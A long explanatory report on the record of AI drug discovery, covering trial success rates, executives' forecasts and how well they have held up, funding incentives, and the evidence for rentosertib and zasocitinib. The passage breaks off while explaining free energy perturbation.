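# What the record of AI drug discovery tells us about automated research

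## How does a drug get from an idea to patients, and where is AI used?

AI drug discovery is the use of machine learning to find new medicines. The software may help choose which molecule in the body a drug should act on, design or pick out the drug, or suggest which disease it should treat. Atomwise, Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Insilico Medicine pioneered the commercial use of deep learning for this work, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2025) dates them to 2012–2014. As of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*, though one disputed candidate was awaiting a decision and others were in large trials. Forecasters study this record because companies have claimed for about a decade that AI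 speeds up this kind of research, and trials have had time to test some of the results.

### From a target to animal tests

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, and changing what it does. That molecule is the drug's target. Biologists choose a target because they expect that blocking or boosting it will make patients better. They base the choice on evidence from genetics, cell experiments and the published literature, which often takes years to gather. They can still be wrong, and they may not find out until patients have taken the drug.

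Chemists then look for a ligand, a molecule that binds the target. According to Szalay, in *AI in drug discovery*, laboratory screening tests hundreds of thousands or even millions of compounds in a few days. That is a tiny fraction of the drug-like molecules that could exist, whose number Szalay puts at around $10^{60}$.

Most ligands never become drugs. A molecule can bind well to its target but also bind to a dozen other proteins, or break down before it reaches the right organ. So in a process called lead optimisation, chemists make and test variants, often hundreds, looking for one that binds selectively and that the body absorbs properly. Researchers then test the molecules that pass in animals, to check that they aren't toxic and that they improve the disease or the closest equivalent the animal can have.

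Companies must register their clinical trials but not their laboratory projects, so the numbers for these early stages are rough. Niazi gives 10 to 15 years from discovery to market. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the clinical part alone at a median of 10 years in 2025. That leaves at most about five years for everything before the first human dose, though this is only a guide because the totals come from different samples. Even if AI eliminated the laboratory stages, a typical new drug would still take around a decade to reach approval.

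Niazi reports that one in 5,000 discovered compounds reaches the market. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, which implies that only about one compound in 500 is ever tested in people. Nearly all failures therefore happen in the laboratory, but each costs much less than a failed trial.

### Trials in people

Phase I mainly tests safety and dose. According to FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, it takes several months and enrolls 20 to 100 people. They are often healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works. It enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. Phase III is a large trial meant to confirm that the drug works. It enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The sponsor has to choose the endpoint, the measurement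 that decides the result, before the trial starts.

The longest of these durations add up to less than seven years, compared with IQVIA's ten. Slow recruitment and idle time between trials account for part of the difference. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that this idle time grew by three months in 2025.

After Phase III, the company applies to a regulator for approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) allows about 30 months for this step, with six for the company to prepare the application and up to 24 for the FDA to decide. Most applications succeed (83% in one count covering 2003 to 2011), because companies have usually dropped the weak drugs by then.

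Drug developers drop more candidates at Phase II than at any other clinical stage. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Mao and Yan, 2026) attributes 50 to 60% of Phase II failures to drugs that didn't work and another 30% to safety.

### How many drugs get through?

Wong and colleagues reprint an earlier count of 7,455 development programmes from 2006 to 2015. In that count 63.2% of programmes went from Phase I to Phase II, 30.7% from Phase II to Phase III, and 49.6% from Phase III to approval, regulatory review included. The chance that a drug entering Phase I ends up approved is the product:

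0.632 × 0.307 × 0.496 ≈ 0.096, or a little under one in ten.

The multiplication also shows where an improvement would matter most. If AI eliminated all Phase I failures and changed nothing else, the chance of approval would rise from 9.6% to about 15%. Doubling the Phase II success rate instead would raise it to about 19%.

In these counts, "success" means only that the company started the next phase. A company can drop an effective drug because a rival is ahead, or continue with one that barely works.

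Published baselines differ a good deal, most of all for Phase II. The following figures are all from Wong and colleagues, who took some from their own data and some from earlier studies.

| Years | What counts as one programme | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III to approval | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | every pairing of a drug with a disease | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
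| 2003–2011 | each drug in its lead disease only | 66.5% | 39.5% | 58.4% | 15.3% |
| 2006–2015 | every pairing | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| 2000–2015 | every pairing, with missing trials filled in | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 13.8% |

(The phase rates for 2000–2015 don't multiply out to 13.8%, because Wong and colleagues counted the path from Phase I to approval directly.)

More recent figures are lower. BIO's *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report* gives a Phase II success rate of 29%. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* describes an analysis of 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, in which the success rate was 28% for Phase II and 6.7% from Phase I to approval.

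Much of the difference between 29% and the roughly 40% that other writers use comes from what is counted. If a company tries a cancer drug against five kinds of tumour and it succeeds only in the lead one, counting every pairing of drug and disease gives one success in five, while counting only lead diseases gives one in one.

The outlying 58.3% has another cause. Some drugs appear in the records in Phase I and Phase III but not in Phase II. Wong and colleagues assume that each of these drugs passed a Phase II trial that the database missed. Suppose 100 programmes are on record in Phase II and 38 of them move on, a rate of 38%. Adding 48 programmes with a missing Phase II, all assumed to have passed, raises the rate to 86 out of 148, or 58%. Without the assumed passes, Wong and colleagues' own data give 38.2%.

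Phase I has changed too. In Vivo reports that its success rate fell from above 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the latest period. Companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I, look for early signs that the drug works, and stop if they see none, so Phase I was harder to pass in 2023 than in 2007. Average success rates also depend on the mix of diseases. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes ended in approval, compared with 33.4% of programmes for infectious disease vaccines. AI-discovered drugs can therefore be compared with several different "industry averages", and in Phase II the highest is twice the lowest.

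### Where machine learning comes in

To choose a target, researchers use software to search genetic and other molecular data, along with millions of papers and patents, for proteins that might drive a disease. Chemists then look for molecules that fit the target, which is easier if they know its shape. AlphaFold2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts protein shapes well enough that chemists now have a predicted structure for every human protein.

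Molecule design is the older and more common use of AI. Virtual screening, in which a computer estimates whether a molecule will bind, can cover $10^9$ to $10^{15}$ candidates by Szalay's figures, against about $10^6$ in a laboratory. Generative models propose molecules that nobody has made. Other models predict whether a compound will be toxic or how the body will break it down. These methods make good predictions about new combinations of familiar chemical building blocks but poor ones about unfamiliar building blocks.

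Machine learning can also help choose the disease, or the patients within a disease who are likely to respond. Wong and colleagues found that programmes that used a biomarker (a measurable sign such as a gene variant) to select patients had a 10.3% chance of approval, against 5.5% for those that didn't. Some of that difference may arise because biologists already understood the diseases in the biomarker programmes better. But the data needed to train a model to make these choices are scarce. Szalay points out that every patient's biochemistry is slightly different, and that a tumour has usually changed by the time the patient returns, so researchers can't repeat an experiment.

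Finally, companies use AI to plan trials, manage their operations and prepare regulatory documents. This could shorten the ten years of clinical development. Using AI this way doesn't make a drug AI-discovered in any useful sense, since the molecule would be the same without it.

### What does "AI-discovered" mean?

There is no agreed standard for what counts as an AI drug. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now before the FDA, is a disputed case. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics found it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds aimed at a protein that researchers already knew about. Some people call it the first AI drug to near approval, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use", according to AIAIAI.FYI.

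AI played different roles in two other drugs described as AI-discovered. Insilico Medicine credits generative AI with both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, its treatment for scarring of the lungs. Baricitinib was an existing Eli Lilly drug when BenevolentAI used its software to identify it as a treatment for Covid-19. No AI-discovered drug has been approved yet if the term requires a new molecule, but patients have been taking one for years if it also covers finding a new use for an existing drug.

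A drug counts as AI-discovered if machine learning did at least one of three things: chose the target, designed or selected the molecule, or chose the disease or patient group to treat. A useful description therefore specifies which. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sorts drug programmes at smaller companies in much this way. Most used AI on the molecule, typically against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, only a handful did both, and a smaller portion used it to choose the disease. Existing drugs with a new use dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 but made up only about 15% of it by 2023, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*.

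The distinction matters because the chances of getting each part right multiply, much as the chances of passing each phase do. Alexandra Snyder, head of research at the AI drug company Generate Biomedicines, told a National Academies panel that a medicine's chance of success is the product of having the right target, the right medicine for that target and the right people to give it to. Even an excellent molecule will fail in Phase II if it targets the wrong protein. So a drug with an AI-designed molecule and a well-known target is a test of AI's chemistry, but gives almost no evidence about whether AI can work out what causes a disease.

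### Eroom's law

Drug research became less productive for decades even as its tools improved. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell measures productivity as the number of new drugs the FDA approves per billion inflation-adjusted dollars the industry spends on research. This number fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend in 2012 by spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

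The number of approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 and has roughly doubled since. Spending per approval also grew, and Niazi now puts it at more than $2.6 billion. Yet over the same sixty years, DNA sequencing, automated screening and computational chemistry came into wide use or became cheaper by orders of magnitude.

In Scannell's explanation, the drug industry's past successes make new ones harder. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire but work as well as ever, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a good, inexpensive rival. Companies therefore move to diseases where earlier research failed, which tend to be those where laboratory and animal tests are worst at predicting how well a drug will work in patients.

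The measure is crude because it gives a marginal cancer drug the same weight as a Covid vaccine, and an approval from the 1960s the same weight as one today. Still, no plausible correction would turn a hundredfold fall into a rise. The decline stopped around 2010 and there has been a modest recovery since, partly because companies turned to rare diseases with identifiable genetic causes and fewer patients per drug. Scannell expected AI to have a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. He based that forecast largely on reviews and blog posts from 2019 to 2021, so it is a prediction to check against later trials rather than evidence about them.

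### Why forecasters watch drug discovery

Automated R&D means research and development in which AI does most of the work that people used to do. Automation is a matter of degree, and a company where software proposes molecules while chemists and doctors do everything else is still some way from automated R&D.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Better systems would find ways to build still better ones, and each round would come faster than the last. How far this could go depends partly on whether the steps that AI can't speed up limit the overall speed.

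Drug discovery offers evidence on that last point because AI took over some steps years ago and is barely used in others. It also has decades of pre-AI success rates for comparison, and trial endpoints that a company can't quietly change after seeing the results. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that AI research doesn't have to wait to see whether patients get better.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and others whose forecasts mostly fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The panellists also forecast what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered ones. Drugs spend a median of ten years in the clinic, so most of those that could count towards that share by the early 2030s are already in human trials.

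## What did companies and AI laboratories promise, and by when?

Predictions that computers would transform drug discovery are much older than today's AI companies. In October 1981, *Fortune* ran a cover story about Merck designing drugs by computer and called it the next industrial revolution. Andreas Bender, a Cambridge chemist who co-founded two drug discovery companies, placed that cover in the first of three waves of enthusiasm in his 2021 talk *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. He dated the second to around 2000 and said the third was under way. He also cited a 2001 forecast in *Trends in Biotechnology* that the number of drug targets would grow from 483 to between 3,000 and 10,000. A 2017 estimate put the number at about 667.

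That forecast had a number but no date, and many of the grander statements about AI and medicine have neither. When Oracle's Larry Ellison said at the White House in January 2025 that AI could lead to a cancer vaccine, he gave no date, so nobody can show that he was wrong. The statements below are easier to check, although some are closer to hopes than promises.

| Made in | By | Promise | Due | Status on 5 December 2026 |
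|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2010s | Recursion | Treatments for 100 genetic diseases | 2025 | Missed |
| January 2020 | Exscientia | An AI-designed molecule in human trials | 2020 | Met |
| January 2020 | Exscientia | AI could be creating all new drugs | End of the 2020s | Not yet due |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists | Not yet due |
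| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis (Isomorphic Labs) | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed, though Hassabis says he misspoke |
| April 2025 | Hassabis | A cure for all disease, "maybe" | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| September 2025 | Hassabis | Drug discovery in months instead of years | About 2027 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Isomorphic's first clinical trials | End of 2026 | Not yet due, no sign of a trial |
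| 2026 | Hassabis | A complete drug design engine | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due |
| August 2026 | Amodei | Cures for most human disease possible | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due |

Only three of the ten promises have reached their deadlines. Most of those that would matter to patients are due in the 2030s, so this record can't yet show that the big forecasts are wrong.

### Fast candidates and approved drugs

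The best-known early announcement came in January 2020, when the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, said that AI had designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that it was entering Phase I trials. They said the early research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an average of about four and a half years. (They later dropped the drug.) Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that AI could potentially be creating all new drugs by the end of the decade.

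The 12-month claim described work the partners had already finished, at the stage where AI had the most to offer. Other companies have made similar claims. PsiThera, which designs drugs for immune diseases, credits its software with taking one programme from first hits to lead optimisation in four months (Dogum, *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*). A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* also found that AI had become good at identifying drug candidates, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026).

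Companies have a fairly good record of keeping promises about how quickly they will reach a drug candidate, but they choose the start and end points themselves, as well as the average they compare with. Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, has set a target that should be easier to check. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) quotes him as saying that he would "like to see" discovery take months instead of years "in the next couple of years". That makes the target due in about 2027.

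Companies have done worse at keeping promises about treatments. Recursion, an American company that uses robots to photograph cells and machine learning to interpret the images, aimed in its early years to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. In *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that none of its compounds had reached the market by September of that year. The company had shelved three candidates in May, after merging with Exscientia. The target was out of reach even if "finding" a treatment meant only getting it into clinical trials. Rogelberg cites a Boston Consulting Group count of more than 200 AI biotechnology companies that had together put 75 drugs or vaccines into trials, fewer than the number of diseases Recursion alone had hoped to treat.

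The FDA could approve the first AI drug in early 2027, when its decision on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib is due, according to AIAIAI.FYI, though people dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

### Isomorphic's first human trial

Isomorphic spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to build a drug business on AlphaFold. In early 2025 Hassabis said the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In July Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that human trials were the next big milestone. The year ended without a trial. At Davos on 20 January 2026 Hassabis gave a new date, the end of 2026, which Reuters reported as a delay (*Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026).

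Hassabis told Bloomberg in May 2026 that he "misspoke" and had been referring to pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun (Quartz, 2026). Pre-clinical trials are laboratory and animal tests, so that would have been a much smaller promise. He may well have misspoken, but it seems fair to count the date as missed, because Murdoch was also talking about human trials in mid-2025 and Reuters still understood the promise that way in January 2026.

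At the time of the Bloomberg interview, Isomorphic was still aiming for the end of 2026. Later that month, in Garfinkle's *Demis Hassabis on his rush to 'solve all disease'* (2026), Hassabis declined to give any timeline and said only that "a bunch" of programmes were in pre-clinical work and going very well. In November, the company's funding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) described its first programmes as heading towards clinical trials but again gave no date. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) pointed out that the announcement didn't name the first drug either.

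No public report up to early December shows that Isomorphic has begun a trial. The Dutch news site WATTBA reported on 24 November that the first test in people was still to come (*Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen*, 2026). Isomorphic could still start one in the last weeks of the year, but it looks more likely to miss its date a second time.

Isomorphic has gone five years without a human trial, which isn't unusual for a new drug company. Conventional projects take up to about five years to reach a first human dose, and Isomorphic also had to build its software. It signed its first deals with large drug companies only in 2024. But so far it has been no faster to the clinic than the conventional drug development it hopes to replace.

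### Cures for disease

Hassabis made his most quoted forecast on the American television programme *60 Minutes* on 20 April 2025. He said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. When the interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach: "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." He did not define a cure. Dattani and Trefethen quote the same words in *Hard Drugs*, a podcast about medical innovation, and spend an episode discussing whether he is right.

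He gave a more detailed schedule on the 20VC podcast in 2026, which the Ukrainian site Hvylya summarised. Isomorphic is working first on the chemistry, which means designing compounds, checking that they aren't toxic and getting their other properties right. He expected a complete drug design engine within five to ten years and called regulation the harder problem.

This is hard to reconcile with the television forecast. If the engine is ready between 2031 and 2036, and drugs still spend about ten years in clinical development, the drugs it designs would reach patients between 2041 and 2046. For all disease to be cured by about 2035, trials would have to become much shorter or researchers would have to find most of the cures before the engine is complete.

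Amodei, a former biologist, runs Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he argued that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. The five to ten years begin once "powerful AI" exists, as the technology site The Decoder explained, but short quotations often leave out this condition. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He also acknowledged that physical experiments, poor data and clinical trials would limit the pace, according to a summary on the brokerage site Webull.

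On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that curing most human disease would be possible in "~5-10 years", adding that this might sound crazy even to biologists. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, compared this with Hassabis's forecast and complained that the estimate "didn't age a day" in 16 months.

It's a good line but a little unfair, because the two estimates came from different people. Amodei's own dates haven't slipped. If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, the earliest year he considered, his essay would also have put the cures between 2031 and 2036. But in the sentence Pearlman quotes, the five to ten years have already begun. That makes the new forecast easier to check, although "possible to cure" is imprecise, since a cure could exist for years before trials prove that it works.

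Some people in the drug industry expect much less. Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, calls himself "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in ten years. David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2026) that AI was far from curing cancer because the models had learned human language and not the language of chemistry and biology. That may be true of chatbots, but it doesn't apply to systems like AlphaFold.

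### Money comes before evidence

Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook that Primack and Rychlewski cite. Boston Consulting Group gave a much lower total in 2025, just over $18 billion. Rogelberg, also citing PitchBook, reports about $1.8 billion of investment in 2021, the peak year up to then. Six years at that rate would total only about $11 billion, so the two PitchBook figures must cover different sets of companies or deals. The $40 billion probably depends on a broad definition of an AI drug company.

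Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. Jensen (2026) noted in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the last two were the largest cash infusions in biotechnology that year. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) puts the company's estimated value at $50 billion, although it had no drug in trials. Isomorphic raised more than $7 billion of the total after the end of 2025, so missing the first trial date did not deter investors.

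AI laboratories have also been buying companies. Dogum's list for 2026 includes Anthropic's purchase of the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio.

This way of paying for research rewards early announcements. A company can raise money as soon as it announces a new molecule or an ambitious date, years before trial results test the claim. If it waited for Phase II results before announcing anything, it would need another way to pay for Phase II. Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, told Rogelberg that smaller companies increasingly develop their own drugs instead of working with big partners because they want to show that their technology works "sooner than later".

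In his talk, Bender described the same incentives as an insider. He argued that hype brings money and fame, while realism is boring. He said managers who have spent millions on AI need a success to show their investors, so they report results selectively and everyone declares victory. Investors do sell when bad results eventually arrive. Recursion's shares fell by more than 10% in September 2024, after a mid-stage trial found that one of its drugs was safe but produced little evidence that it worked.

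The big forecasts also came from people whose companies needed capital. Sherwood News reported that Anthropic was trying to roughly double its valuation when Amodei's essay appeared. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when he made the August 2026 forecast. This doesn't show that he was insincere. He wrote in the essay that he meant his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and he has said that he tries to avoid sounding like a propagandist. But executives who are raising money have much more reason to publicise an optimistic date than a pessimistic one, which is a reason to discount their dates.

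### How they explain the delays

A spokesperson for Recursion told Rogelberg that the company's decision to shelve three drugs was "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger. Schoenhaus blamed the wider industry's troubles largely on high interest rates, possible tariffs and cuts to research budgets at large drug companies. He also said that human biology "is still a mystery" however much data a company has.

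Lack of money could plausibly explain delays at small companies, since PitchBook counted fewer than half as many deals in 2025 as in 2021. But it doesn't explain Isomorphic's delay, because Isomorphic had Alphabet's backing and raised $600 million in the year it missed its target date.

Schoenhaus said in September 2025 that the next 12 months of trial data would be critical. A year later, the review that Primack and Rychlewski describe called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

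Investors who spoke to Primack and Rychlewski pointed to the stages after a molecule exists. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners wanted more biological data and faster regulation, but still expected AI to transform the industry eventually. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital was more pessimistic. He said the biggest costs are in Phase II and III trials, and he feared that AI would help with the statistics and paperwork but not with enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

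Trials take long enough to explain why a molecule designed in 2021 isn't on sale yet. But anyone who set a date already knew how long trials take, so their length is a poor excuse for missing it. Primack and Rychlewski note that many of AI's proponents had claimed they would shorten these timelines.

Hassabis told Garfinkle that "we don't measure ourselves by one individual program," because Isomorphic aims to build a platform that can solve all disease. That's a reasonable way to run a research company, since most individual drugs fail. But it leaves outsiders little to check before the 2030s except whether Isomorphic's drugs enter trials on time and how they do there.

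On the day he made his cure forecast, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He called this "totally on us". According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he also wrote of "early glimmers" in biology and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

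## How strong is the evidence for the two most advanced drugs?

Two drugs have come closest to being the treatments the industry promised. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring, entered Phase III in September 2026. Zasocitinib, a pill that Nimbus Therapeutics designed and Takeda now owns, has finished its Phase III trials for psoriasis and is under FDA review.

The evidence for zasocitinib is strong and comes from about 2,400 patients. The evidence that rentosertib works comes from 71 patients, and only 18 of them took the dose that looked good. But rentosertib has a much stronger claim to be an AI discovery.

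### How Insilico found rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually replaces working lung with scar tissue, and nobody knows what starts it. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) notes that earlier targets for IPF had failed to produce effective treatments. Insilico therefore looked for a new target.

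*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes PandaOmics, the software Insilico developed and used to search for a target. The researchers trained its models on molecular data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. In one part of the search, they trained the model on data up to a fixed date to predict which targets would later prove to be of interest. They then restricted the search largely to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, and favoured targets that a small molecule could block and that were new enough to patent. Insilico chose a kinase called TNIK from the resulting short list.

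The software ranked the targets, but people decided what kind they wanted. Kinases were a sensible choice because chemists have decades of experience making drugs that block them.

It's hard to say how surprising TNIK was as a target. According to *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis*, the protein takes part in several signalling pathways relevant to scarring, including Wnt and TGF-β, which fibrosis researchers already knew well. A model trained on the literature might have found a connection that everyone had missed, or it might have put together what a few specialists partly knew. Either way, Insilico had to run experiments to find out whether blocking TNIK would help.

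Insilico used generative AI to design the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the system started from the structure of TNIK's "hinge", the strip of a kinase where ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, attaches. It generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular point on the hinge and had a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. Chemists have designed kinase drugs this way for years. The AI contributed a new molecule that fit this design and also had the other properties a drug needs. People still had to make the compounds and test them in cells and animals.

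Ren and colleagues report that it took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to choosing a candidate for development. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the industry standard, so the saving would be one and a half to three and a half years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* adds an out-of-pocket cost of about $150,000 but warns that the industry reported both figures itself. That can't be the full cost, since 18 months of salaries for even a small team would exceed it.

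The later steps took much longer. Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, began Phase I a year later and Phase II in 2023. Five and a half years passed between the choice of the molecule and the first Phase III patient. AI probably sped up the discovery of rentosertib, but most of the drug's history so far has been clinical development at an ordinary pace.

### The 71-patient trial

Ren and colleagues report that a randomised, placebo-controlled Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue testing. They also report similar results from a separate Phase I trial in China.

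The first test in patients was a Phase IIa trial, an early and usually small Phase II trial. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. Doctors at 21 sites in China randomly assigned 71 people with IPF to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Seventeen took a placebo. The other three groups, of 18 patients each, took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on their usual medicines.

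The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients who had any adverse event during treatment. That happened to 12 of the 17 patients on placebo (71%), 13 of the 18 on the lowest dose (72%), and 15 of 18 (83%) in each of the other two groups. Serious adverse events that the investigators linked to treatment were uncommon and about as frequent in every group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists low potassium.

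Those side effects are hard to interpret because nintedanib, one of the standard IPF drugs, also causes diarrhoea and liver problems. A trial with 18 patients per group can't reliably separate the effects of rentosertib from those of the drugs patients were already taking. It also can't rule out rarer harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 20, a group of 18 has about a 40% chance of containing no cases.

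Attention went to a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. FVC normally falls as IPF progresses. In the 60 mg group it rose by an average of 98.4 mL, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL.

The two intervals overlap a good deal. What matters is the difference between the groups, which is 118.7 mL. Working back from the widths of the intervals gives standard errors of about 45 and 49 mL, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly

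$$118.7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{45^2 + 49^2} \approx 119 \pm 130 \text{ mL},$$

or from about −10 to 250 mL. (This is a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent and ignores any adjustments for differences between the patients.) The data are therefore compatible with a very large benefit and also, just about, with none.

Some reviews have made this result sound stronger than it is. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls 98.4 mL a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that figure is the change within the top-dose group. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that it exceeds the smallest change that matters to patients, about 80 mL. The average does, but its confidence interval extends well below 80 mL.

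There are two more reasons to expect the true effect to be smaller. The trial tested three doses, and in a small trial the best result among several groups is usually partly due to chance. The estimate is also suspiciously large. Nerandomilast, an IPF drug that the FDA approved in 2025, beat placebo by about 69 mL after a full year in a trial of 1,177 patients. Rentosertib's estimated advantage over placebo was over two-thirds larger after only 12 weeks.

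On the other hand, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that blood levels of COL1A1 and FAP, two proteins connected with the production of scar tissue, fell at the top dose. If the FVC result were only noise, there would be no particular reason for these markers to improve too. This makes it more likely that the drug is affecting the scarring process, though not necessarily enough to help patients.

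Other IPF drugs have looked this good at the same stage. Galapagos tested ziritaxestat for 12 weeks in 23 patients, and FVC rose by 8 mL on the drug and fell by 87 mL on placebo. The company then began two Phase III trials with about 1,300 patients but stopped both in 2021. The drug did not slow the loss of lung function. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes encouraging 12-week results for bexotegrast, which reduced a marker of collagen in the lungs by 20% and slowed the decline in FVC. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, abandoned the follow-up trial in 2025 on the advice of safety monitors.

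The Phase IIa trial seems to have justified a larger one. It provided the first controlled evidence from patients for a drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule, and the results were about as good as a 12-week trial of 71 patients could produce. But it doesn't establish that rentosertib works, and it was limited to patients in China. Insilico also registered a 12-week US trial for 60 adults.

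### Rentosertib's Phase III trial

Insilico dosed the first Phase III patient in September 2026. Large IPF trials normally treat patients for 52 weeks and use the change in FVC over that year as the primary endpoint. A year is long enough for the disease to progress noticeably in the placebo group, and with several hundred patients per group the margin of error shrinks from 130 mL to a few tens of mL. A trial of that size could detect an effect the size of nerandomilast's, which the Phase IIa trial had almost no chance of detecting.

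Boehringer Ingelheim's trial of nerandomilast took about two years from its first patient to its first results. At that pace, results from rentosertib's trial would come in the second half of 2028. Insilico could easily take longer, because Boehringer is a large company that already sold an IPF drug and knew the hospitals. A regulator would then need time to review the application, so approval before 2029 is unlikely.

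Rentosertib's chances of approval are probably somewhat worse than the usual one in two for a drug in Phase III, because IPF drugs have often failed in late trials and there is less evidence for this one than is usual at this stage. Many companies would have run a second, larger Phase II trial first.

### How Nimbus designed zasocitinib

Nimbus took much less risk with its target, TYK2, an enzyme inside immune cells that relays signals from interleukin-23, one of the main drivers of psoriasis. Human genetics had already linked TYK2 to autoimmune disease, and Bristol Myers Squibb was testing its own TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, which went on sale for psoriasis in 2022. Biologists therefore had good reason to think blocking TYK2 would work.

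The chemical difficulty for Nimbus was to find a molecule that bound tightly to TYK2 without blocking its three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. These relatives regulate a much wider range of processes in the body, and blocking them can cause unwanted effects on the blood and metabolism.

It worked with Schrödinger, a software company that had helped to found it. Their main tool was free energy perturbation, a way of calculating from physics how a small change to a molecule will affect its binding. Suppose chemists have molecule A and wonder whether a variant, B, would bind better. The computer simulates the gradual transformation of A into B twice, once in the protein's binding site and once in plain water, and calculates the energy each transformation requires. The difference between the two gives the change in binding strength:

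$$\Delta\Delta G = \Delta G_{\text{protein}}(A \to B) - \Delta G_{\text{water}}(A \to B)$$

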